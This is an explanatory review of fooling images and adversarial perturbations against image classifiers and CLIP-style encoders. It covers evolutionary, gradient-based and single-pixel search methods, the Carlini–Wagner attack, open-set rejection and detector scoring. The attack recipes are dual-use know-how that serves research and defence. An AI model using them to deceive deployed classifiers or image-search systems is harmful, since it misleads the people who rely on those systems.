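# Fooling images, adversarial perturbations and open-set classifiers that reject unknown inputs

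## Classifier confidence and three kinds of misleading input

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "starfish" or "baseball", and a number that people usually read as its confidence. A fooling image is a picture that the classifier labels with high confidence even though people cannot recognise the labelled object in it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) coined the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, after producing pictures of static and abstract patterns that a standard network assigned to everyday classes with more than 99% confidence. An adversarial image is a real photograph that has been changed too slightly for people to notice but that the classifier now labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

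Some classifiers can output "unknown" instead of a known class. Their designers mostly intended this for unfamiliar objects. Whether it also works against images built to deceive depends a good deal on what the confidence score measures.

### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. A neural network passes this list through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that it acquired in training, and ends with one number for each of the K classes in its training data. These numbers, $a_1, \dots, a_K$, are the logits: raw scores, positive or negative, with no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

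$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{e^{a_1} + e^{a_2} + \dots + e^{a_K}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, gives a picture logits of 2, 1 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the classifier labels the picture "cat" with confidence 0.66.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though every raw score is now strongly negative. An image that matches no class well can therefore get the same confidence as one that passably resembles a cat. Confidence also rises when the competing scores fall, even if the cat score stays the same. Logits of 2, −5 and −5, for example, give "cat" a probability of 0.998. Multiplying the original logits by ten also raises the probability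 of "cat", to 0.99995.

Softmax probabilities over K classes must add up to 1, so some class always gets at least 1/K. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability and cannot return "none of these" for any input. *Recognition Awareness* (Katanyukul and Nakjai, 2021) treats $p_k$ as the probability of class k given the picture and given that the picture belongs to one of the K classes. If the picture belongs to none of them, the second condition is false and $p_k$ has no clear meaning.

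Classifiers can assign high probability to one class even when the input is random noise, so low confidence is not a reliable warning of strange inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 samples of random noise to networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. A network with a softmax output erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. Using ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be near zero at once, reduced the error rate to 68%. Softmax therefore contributes to the problem, but most of the errors remained without it.

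Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the near-linear behaviour of the layers beneath the softmax. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, the same stretching as in the numerical example. They also tested a radial basis function network, whose scores fall with distance from a learned centre. It made no errors on the noise, but such networks generalise poorly to ordinary pictures. These experiments used small networks and small images, but *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) still describes softmax probabilities as an unreliable way to identify unknown classes.

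### Open-set recognition

Ordinary training makes the closed-set assumption that every picture the classifier will ever receive belongs to a class in its training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on cats and dogs, for which nothing else exists. Open-set recognition drops the assumption. The system receives pictures of both known and unknown classes, and it must label the known ones correctly and reject the rest. Its output is a number from 1 to K for one of the K known classes, or 0 for "unknown".

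The usual design, described in *SmoothOperator* (2026), keeps the classifier and adds a score S(x) for how likely the picture x is to belong to one of the known classes. If S(x) reaches a threshold θ, the system reports the most probable known class; otherwise it reports "unknown". The simplest choice for S is the largest softmax probability. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which instead compares a picture's logits with the typical logits of each class.

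The formal definition of the task comes from Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Their argument starts from the shape of the regions that a classifier carves out. A linear classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds cuts the space of possible inputs in two and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon that falls on that side becomes a dog. Scheirer and colleagues call the territory far from the training samples open space, and they define open space risk as the share of the "dog" region that lies there:

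$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here f(x) is 1 where the system reports the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space that the system labels "dog", and $S_O$ is a large ball that contains both O and the training dogs. If the "dog" region has a volume of 100 and 90 of it lies far from any training dog, the risk is 0.9. The linear classifier does much worse. Its risk is roughly $1 - (r/R)^d$, where r is the radius of a ball that contains the training data, R is the radius of the larger ball, and d is the number of dimensions. If R is twice r and d is 10, the risk is about 0.999.

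On this definition, an open-set recogniser minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_O$ is the open space risk, $R_E$ measures errors on the training data, and λ sets the weight of those errors against the open space risk. Without the open space risk, this is ordinary classification. The training error term is needed because a system could otherwise do well by recognising almost nothing.

Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as "only one theoretical possibility". Bendale and Boult point out a larger gap in the definition, which does not specify how to measure distance from the training data or in which space. It could be measured in pixels, logits or the layers in between. This choice matters a great deal for pictures made to deceive, though it may look like a technicality for photographs of unfamiliar objects.

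### Three inputs and their right answers

A photograph of an unknown class is an unaltered picture of something outside the classes a classifier knows, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. The correct output is "unknown". In an example from Bendale and Boult, a network labeled a picture of rocks "baseball". Some of these photographs get low confidence and others do not, which is why Boult et al., in *Learning and the Unknown*, insist that "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier can have low confidence because a picture is ambiguous between two known classes, and it can have high confidence when a picture shows something entirely new.

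A fooling image is an image that someone makes to get a classifier to report a chosen class, called the target class. It shows no object that people would recognise as that class, and the right answer is again "unknown".

When an adversarial image shows a known class, the classifier should identify that class rather than reject the image. If a person still sees a hammerhead shark, the classifier should label it "hammerhead shark". A detector that flags every adversarial image prevents wrong labels but doesn't recover the correct ones, so it solves only part of the problem.

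### One search with two starting points

Fooling images and adversarial images can come out of the same search. Let x be the base image from which the search starts, t the target class, D the number of pixel values and α the target confidence. The task is to find a change r such that

$$p_t(x + r) > \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0, 255]^D$$

The second condition only ensures that the result is a valid picture. If x is random noise, the result is a fooling image. If x is a photograph of another class and r stays small, the result is an adversarial image and r is the adversarial perturbation. Katanyukul and Nakjai made both kinds this way, with α set to 0.9.

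Katanyukul and Nakjai had loosened a formula from Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest perturbation r, by Euclidean length, that makes the classifier name the target class. The looser version requires a stated confidence instead of only the label, and it puts no limit on the size of r. The missing limit hardly matters for a noise base, provided that the result does not begin to look like the target class. It matters a lot for a photograph, because a large enough r could replace the shark with a baseball, and the classifier would then be right. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) therefore keeps the small distance between the two pictures in its definition of an adversarial example. Katanyukul and Nakjai instead relied on looking at the results.

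The formula also shows why the simplest defence, a confidence threshold, fails. Suppose a system rejects every picture whose largest softmax probability is below 0.8. If a search alters an image until the target class's probability exceeds 0.9, the system will accept the result, whatever the base image was.

Very small changes can be enough because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel shifts by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, weights averaging 0.01 in size and a shift of one brightness step (1/255), the score rises by about 6, which would lift "horse" from 0.10 to about 0.98 in the three-class example above. Deep networks are not linear,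 so this calculation only illustrates the scale of the effect, but the changes measured on them are also tiny. On 64 images for AlexNet, a widely used network with 1,000 classes, Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 on the same 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps.

If each pixel value of an image is drawn at random between 0 and 1, its typical difference from any given photograph is at least 0.29 (the square root of 1/12), more than forty times the distortion just mentioned. A fooling image that starts from such noise stays far from every training image unless r is very large. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the region a classifier assigns to each class may be much larger than the area that the training images occupy. A fooling image can lie deep inside the target class's region and still be far from the real examples, while an adversarial image lies just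 across the border from the photograph it came from.

A detector that measured distance in pixels would therefore catch the noise but miss the altered photograph. For this reason, Bendale and Boult distinguish adversarial images from standard open space risk, and ask whether some layer of the network places them far from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro also treats inputs near the training data as the hard case for unfamiliar data in general, and describes far ones as "very easy to detect".

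That last claim seems too strong. Distance helps a detector only if its score changes with distance, and the noise experiment on MNIST shows that softmax confidence does not. In Valdenegro-Toro's own example, a model trained on digits gives some pictures of clothing very low uncertainty, although the notes list that clothing dataset as far from the digits. Distance in pixels also doesn't determine distance in logits, which OpenMax uses, because the search for r moves the logits. It is reasonable to expect noise-based fooling images to be easier to detect, but only a test of the same detector on both kinds can show this.

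### Scoring a detector

Such tests treat detection as a yes-or-no question. Images the detector should flag are positives, and ordinary photographs are negatives. Precision is the share of flagged images that are positives, and recall is the share of positives that the detector flagged. The F-measure combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) works through a 20-item example that applies directly to detecting fooling images. Suppose 5 of 20 images are fooling images, and a detector flags 9 images, 3 of them fooling images. Precision is 3/9, or 0.33, recall is 3/5, or 0.6, and the F-measure is 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all 20 images that the detector sorted correctly, is higher than precision, at 0.6. If 10 of the 20 were fooling images and the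 rates of hits and false alarms stayed the same, precision would nearly double to 0.6 solely because the mix of images changed.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold. To avoid choosing a single threshold, researchers rank the images from most to least suspicious, lower the threshold step by step, and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose the five fooling images rank 1st, 3rd, 8th, 12th and 16th. Precision at those ranks is 1, 0.67, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.31, and the average, 0.54, is a common estimate of the area. Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against joining the points with straight lines, because precision does not change linearly between them.

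A detector that ranks images at random scores an area equal to the share of positives, here 5/20, or 0.25. The baseline is 0.5 only when positives and negatives are equally common. In one of the main experiments on adversarial images, Katanyukul and Nakjai mixed 15,000 such images with 50,000 ordinary photographs. A random classifier should therefore score about 0.231, but they report 0.317, averaged over ten runs. With this many images, chance variation cannot explain so wide a gap. The way they computed the area may be responsible, and if so, the areas they report for real detectors could also be inflated.

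## Fooling images made by evolution and by gradient ascent

Nguyen and colleagues found fooling images while testing whether a search guided only by a network's confidence would produce pictures that people could also recognise. There was some reason to expect that it would. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred recognisable pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations, and a classifier often gave those pictures labels close to the visitors' own. When the classifier made the choices instead, the search mostly produced static and abstract patterns.

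The experiments used two networks. LeNet, a small network that classifies MNIST digits, got 0.94% of its test images wrong. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

### How the searches work

An evolutionary algorithm alters candidates at random and keeps the alterations that score better. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. The version used here, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one slot per class, and each slot holds the best image found so far for that class. One step goes as follows:

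1. Pick an image at random from the archive.
2. Alter it at random.
3. Run the classifier on the result and read off the probability of every class.
4. Put the new image into every slot whose current occupant scores lower for that class.

A single search therefore covers all 1,000 target classes, and a variation on the best "lizard" image so far can become the best "starfish" image.

Pixel evolution, the simplest variant, directly mutates the numbers that make up the image. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 grey values, and an ImageNet image has 256 × 256 pixels with three values each, or 196,608 numbers. Each number starts as uniform random noise between 0 and 255. It initially has a 10% chance of changing in each mutation, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Taken literally, this schedule changes fewer than one number per mutation, on average, after about 14,000 generations for an ImageNet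 image, so the last part of a long run can achieve very little.

Pattern evolution changes a small drawing program instead of the pixels themselves. The program, a compositional pattern-producing network, takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and returns its colour. Its nodes compute simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A sine of the vertical position gives stripes that repeat from top to bottom, and a bell curve of the horizontal position gives left-right symmetry. The program starts with no hidden nodes and gains them over time. Because one program draws the whole picture, a single mutation can change thousands of pixels in a coordinated way.

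Gradient ascent is faster but requires the classifier's weights. It calculates how the target class's probability $p_t$ would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and then moves all of them slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_t(x)$$

where η is the step size. The base image is the average of the ImageNet photographs plus faint noise, with a standard deviation of one brightness step. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the update until the target class reached 99.99%.

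### Results on digits and on ImageNet

On MNIST, every run of pixel evolution produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits within 50 generations, each classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Pattern evolution needed only a few generations. Its images shared some features with the digits. Those labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half.

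Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a small training set might be the cause, so they turned to ImageNet. Pixel evolution did much worse there. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or above. Pattern evolution reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most correctly classified photographs would therefore also accept about half of the evolved patterns.

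Gradient ascent reached 99.99% confidence on the 20 example classes shown, but the paper gives no median over all 1,000 classes, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the other two methods. Penalising large pixel values made the images easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

The evolved patterns often contain some fragment of the target class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeat the fragment, and when the researchers erased some of the copies by hand, confidence usually fell a little. A real remote control has one set of buttons, so a network that had learned its overall shape should presumably be less confident when the set repeats, but AlexNet seems to have added up local evidence instead.

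Fooling images were hardest to make for dogs and cats, which have far more ImageNet classes than, say, cars. One explanation is that AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats and overfitted them less. The other is that softmax makes similar classes compete. A pattern that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" probably raises the one for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and if the two are equal, neither class can exceed 50%. The experiments do not separate these explanations. If the softmax explanation is right, low confidence on a fooling image can result from having many similar labels, even if the network has not learned any better what a dog looks like.

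### Transfer to other networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images made for one network also fool another, using pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The second network gave the same top label as the first to 64.4% of the evolved patterns on ImageNet and 46.0% on MNIST. This suggests that the blind spots are not all accidents of individual networks. The MNIST result is less impressive because random guessing would already give about 10% agreement among ten digits, compared with 0.1% among 1,000 ImageNet classes.

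Two networks that gave an image the same label were usually not both highly confident in it. Both ImageNet networks gave at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images, compared with 27.3% for the MNIST pair. (The threshold is 99.99% in the article's main text and 99% in its supplement.) When the labels agreed, the network that had guided the search was nearly always more confident.

Transfer was weaker between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a newer and more accurate network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. Both rates are still about 200 times what guessing would give. Some of what the search exploits must therefore come from the training photographs, or from what convolutional networks in general learn from them.

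Evolution also found fooling images when the score was the mean confidence of three networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. Within 4,000 generations, it reached a mean of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. A mean of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so those images fooled all three. The median over all classes was 65.2%, and the typical image may have fooled only AlexNet and its close variant CaffeNet. An image that scored 100% on those two and 0% on GoogLeNet would have a mean of 66.7%.

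### Why the regions are so large

Nguyen and colleagues explain all this by the kind of model that a classifier is. A discriminative model learns only $p(k \mid x)$, the probability of class k given the image x. A generative model also learns how common images like x are in the first place, $p(x)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)$$

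If two classes are equally common, and a meaningless pattern has a density of $10^{-50}$ among starfish pictures and $10^{-53}$ among baseball pictures, the probability of "starfish" is 0.999. Both densities are tiny, but the first is a thousand times larger. A discriminative model outputs only the probability, not the densities. Its training does not confine a class's region to the neighbourhood of that class's photographs, so a search can find images far from them that the model classifies with high confidence.

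One apparent remedy is to learn p(x) as well and distrust the label when p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues proposed this but could not test it because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

Four years later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the premise on smaller pictures in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate p(x) exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the density Glow gave to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported it in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where D is the number of pixel values, so a lower value means a more probable image.

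A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 bits per pixel value on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on images of house numbers. Lower scores mean higher probability density, so the model assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on. Over 3,072 pixel values, the difference of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits, a factor of about $2^{3300}$ in density. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders showed the same reversal, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers assigned lower density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

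The cause is easier to see with single numbers. Fit a bell curve to data with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density at a point z is $-z^2/2$ plus a constant, so the training data average −0.5 plus that constant. New data with the same mean but a variance of 0.5 average −0.25 plus the constant, which is higher, because they crowd around the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues derive the analogous expression for a restricted version of Glow:

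$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{*})\}$$

Here q stands for the foreign pictures and the asterisk for the training pictures, $x_0$ is the mean they share, and the Σ terms measure how widely the pixel values spread around it. The second derivative is negative near a peak, so a smaller spread in the foreign pictures makes the expression positive. Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less. Fading pictures towards grey raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

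None of these pictures was a fooling image, so this is only an indirect test of the proposal. An appendix reports a closer test, in which random noise scored 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, far worse than any photograph, and a uniform grey square scored 0.589, the best value of all. A rule that rejects images with low p(x) would therefore easily reject random noise but accept a uniform grey square. It would probably also reject images from pixel evolution, which look like static, but might well accept smooth patterns with large flat areas.

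Researchers have since tried to repair the measure with methods such as likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity, and typicality tests. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists these methods and objects that they all still reduce the model to one or a few numbers. A typicality test rejects an image whose likelihood is unusually high or low, so it handles both the grey square and the noise. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains from such a test on house numbers and constant images. Likelihood alone still performs poorly. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), the baseline for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers with a model like Glow has an area under the ROC curve below 10%. That area is the chance that the detector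 ranks a randomly chosen foreign image as more suspicious than a familiar one, so random guessing would get 50%.

The most direct support for the proposal comes from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), which presents a classifier that judges an image by how well a generative model of each digit accounts for it. Ordinary networks, and one hardened against adversarial perturbations, gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but the generative classifier did not. Some of that advantage may come from the classifier being hard to attack, because, as the paper notes, its structure prevents the usual calculation of gradients. MNIST is also about the easiest dataset for modelling p(x).

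### Can people recognise the images?

An image counts as a fooling image only if people cannot recognise the target class in it. Nguyen and colleagues judged this by eye and admitted that some of their patterns, including those labelled "chain-link fence" and "bagel", resemble the target class once the viewer knows the label.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns. Beneath each pattern were two labels, AlexNet's own and one drawn at random from the other images, and participants guessed which one AlexNet had chosen. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a harder version that showed all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. Even for eight images of coloured static, 81% of participants agreed with it more often than chance. Zhou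 and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification are "robustly related".

The 88% is a share of participants, though, and doesn't measure how often they agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* Guessing among 48 labels for 48 images gives one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would also have counted as agreeing with AlexNet. The average agreement was 10.1%, or about five images out of 48. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half the images.

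A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. Nearly everyone could see the chain-link fence, while for 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance. Agreement fell in between for pictures whose colour or curvature narrowed the options. Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing wrong answers that also fitted these features. For a pattern with a bright orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement over ten images was 28.5% with such alternatives, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives.

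Dujmović and colleagues had picked those alternative labels by hand to be confusing, so some drop in agreement was inevitable. But AlexNet had the same labels available, along with hundreds of others, and still gave its choice more than 99% confidence. In another experiment, without hand-picked labels, they generated new static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, and asked people which of three images matched a given class. People agreed with the networks only at chance level, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. They also selected 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label, and offered people either random or hand-picked alternatives. Two networks picked at random agreed on these images more than 90% of the time. A network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time with the hand-picked alternatives, though people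 did better than chance with the random ones.

Zhou and Firestone are right that the patterns are not meaningless to people, who can often find a cue when given a short list of labels. But every one of these tasks supplied the candidate labels, and finding a cue that way is much less than recognising an object. Static made from noise therefore fits the definition of a fooling image well. Only some of the evolved patterns fit it, and the set with the median of 88.11% includes pictures, like the fence, that AlexNet arguably got right.

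### Newer classifiers and image-text models

Fooling images also work on networks newer than AlexNet. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and then ran them on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer. They used the original search budgets and a larger one of 50,000 queries per class, where a query is one run of the classifier on one candidate image.

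They also introduced a much simpler search, SPOOF. It starts from a black canvas, changes one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel, and keeps the change only if the target class's probability rises. There is no population and no gradient. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, in per cent:

| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
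| Pixel evolution | 8,000 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Pixel evolution | 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| Pattern evolution | 2,000 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| Pattern evolution | 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

The AlexNet figures at the original budgets are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues, which makes the rest of the table easier to trust. With more queries, pixel evolution on ImageNet reached 99.91% on the same kind of network. The low median of 21.59% in the 2014 experiments was evidently due to stopping the search too early, not to any resistance in AlexNet.

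ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static. Pixel evolution reached 95% on it, but under 30% on the other two with the same budget. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either kind of evolution, but SPOOF fooled it by changing only 1.25% of the canvas. SPOOF's mean confidence was lower than its median, at 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50, so a minority of classes were harder to fool. Adding a class of fooling images to the training data gave only partial protection.

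Fooling images also exist for models that match images with text, which have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, the best-known of these models, converts an image and a caption into lists of numbers called embeddings and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect match would score 1, but in practice a photograph and a fitting caption reach only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for one image that would match many captions. They started from a random image and used gradients to raise whichever caption's score was lowest at each step. When the captions were the titles of ten famous paintings, the resulting image was unrecognisable but scored about 0.54 on every title, while the real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles.

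A second such image, made for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the validation photographs of those classes. The newer models BLIP and SigLIP were also vulnerable, but the images in that test started from a photograph, so the result is weaker evidence about fooling images in the strict sense.

Freiberger and colleagues blame the modality gap, meaning that CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions of its embedding space. Real photographs therefore never get very close to their captions, and an artificial image can get closer. With the two regions shifted towards each other, the existing image outscored 3.2% of photographs, down from 99.92%. An image found by a new search against the shifted model outscored 63.2%. The gap seems to be part of the cause, and narrowing it makes the attack harder without preventing it.

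It cannot be the whole cause, because a model trained without text has the same weakness. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), from much the same group as SPOOF, adapts that method to embeddings. It starts from a white canvas and keeps single-value changes that bring the canvas's embedding closer to a target. Against CLIP, with 0.29% of the values changed, the canvases had an average similarity of 0.331 to their target captions, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class. The intended caption ranked first among 1,000 for 94.1% of the canvases. DINOv3 learns from images alone, so the target was the average embedding of a class's photographs, and the intended class ranked first for 85.8% of the canvases.

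With 1,000 of the CLIP canvases mixed into 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, a search by class name ranked the canvas made for that class first 32.1% of the time. However, cropping, blurring, resizing or compressing the canvases weakens the effect, and they transfer poorly even between two versions of CLIP. The effect almost disappears when the search for a fooling image starts from dense noise instead of a blank canvas. This is probably a limit of searching one value at a time, since Freiberger and colleagues easily reached high CLIP scores from a random image using gradients.

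So the effect persists in ImageNet classifiers and in the encoders that many image search systems use. There is one illustrative case for models that can discuss a picture in words. Gupta and colleagues made a nearly blank canvas that BiomedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, ranked above 500 real chest X-rays as a match for a report of fluid around the lung. They then gave the canvas to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether it was a lung X-ray. The model's output correctly described it as a black image "with no diagnostic content". But the search had optimised the canvas for BiomedCLIP, and these images transfer badly between models, so the result doesn't show how Qwen would fare against a search aimed at it.

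## What the target confidence changes

The gradient ascent of Nguyen and colleagues stopped at 99.99% confidence, the search of Katanyukul and Nakjai at 90%, and the evolutionary searches after a set number of steps. The target confidence α determines only when a search ends, not which step it takes next. A gradient search with α at 0.9999 therefore follows the same path as one that starts from the same noise with α at 0.9, but goes further along it.

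### Rules for stopping

The earliest an attack can sensibly stop is when the label changes. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) describes one such attack on photographs, DeepFool, which moves the image towards the nearest class border and stops as soon as the classifier reports a different class.

With 1,000 classes, though, a class can rank first with just over 0.1% confidence. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, pixel evolution with the smaller budget succeeded on ResNet-50 for 81% of the target classes, although the median confidence was only 28.67%. Since half of the classes were below that median and only 19% failed, roughly three in ten must have counted as successes with less than 29% confidence. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) avoids this ambiguity by reporting the share of images that get the target label separately from the mean probability of that label among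 the successes.

A fixed budget produces an image for every target class, with varying confidence, while a fixed α keeps the confidence roughly constant but produces no image for classes where the search never reaches α. With α at 99%, for example, the pixel-evolution images of 2014 would have tested a detector on only the 45 classes that were easiest to imitate.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set the stopping point in logits instead of probabilities. Their attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

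$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} a_i(x') - a_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps x′ close to the photograph x, and the constant c balances the two terms. The loss ℓ falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and it stops falling once the target's logit exceeds that one by κ. With κ at 0, the classifier only just favors the target class. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the target class but usually requires a larger change to the photograph.

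### The logit lead behind a probability

A simple case shows how α and a lead in logits are related. Suppose that all K − 1 rivals of the target class have the same logit and that the target's logit is higher by Δ. The softmax formula then reduces to

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + K - 1}$$

Setting this equal to α and solving for Δ gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln(K-1)$$

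The first term depends only on the target confidence, and the second only on the number of classes. The table gives the lead for three situations. In the first situation, only one rival matters, so the second term disappears.

| α | One serious rival | 9 equal rivals (K = 10) | 999 equal rivals (K = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.5 |
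| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 16.1 |

Raising the target confidence from 90% to 99.99% adds 7.0 to the required lead, whatever the number of classes. That is about the same as the total lead of 6.9 needed to reach 50% with 1,000 classes.

Rivals are rarely equal in practice. When the base image is a photograph, the main rival is usually the class the photograph shows. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used the Carlini and Wagner attack with κ between 0 and 4 and obtained confidences from about 50% to over 90%. That range fits a single serious rival, for which leads of 0 and 4 give 50% and 98%. Against 999 equal rivals, a lead of 4 would give only 5%. Reaching the same α may therefore require a larger lead when starting from noise than from a photograph, if the noise leaves many classes roughly equal.

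Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so α constrains those differences but not the logits' absolute values. With 1,000 classes and α at 0.9, the target class could have a logit of 15 and every other class 5.9 for one image, while for another image the target could have 2 and the others −7.1. The target's logit can even fall during the search if the other logits fall faster. A rejection rule such as OpenMax, which uses the logits themselves, could accept one of these images and reject the other.

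Plain gradient ascent on the probability also tends to be slow when the probability is near 0 or 1. Thetarget probability's slope with respect to its logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.001 at a starting probability of 0.1%, and 0.0001 at 99.99%. Carlini and Wagner chose logits for a related reason. Probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c would work throughout.

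### Noise pushed to 100%

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, used a fixed budget and still ended at the top of the scale. They started from random noise and ran 100 steps of gradient ascent towards each of the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. For each dataset they attacked three published networks, one ordinary and two with adversarial training, which means that the training set included adversarial images made during training. Every network gave its ten images 100% confidence. (No finite lead gives exactly 100%, so this is a rounded figure.)

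Adversarial training changed how the images looked but had no visible effect on the confidence. For one of the MNIST networks, a "3", a "4" and a "7" were almost recognisable, and the "ship" images for CIFAR-10 had more blue near the corners.

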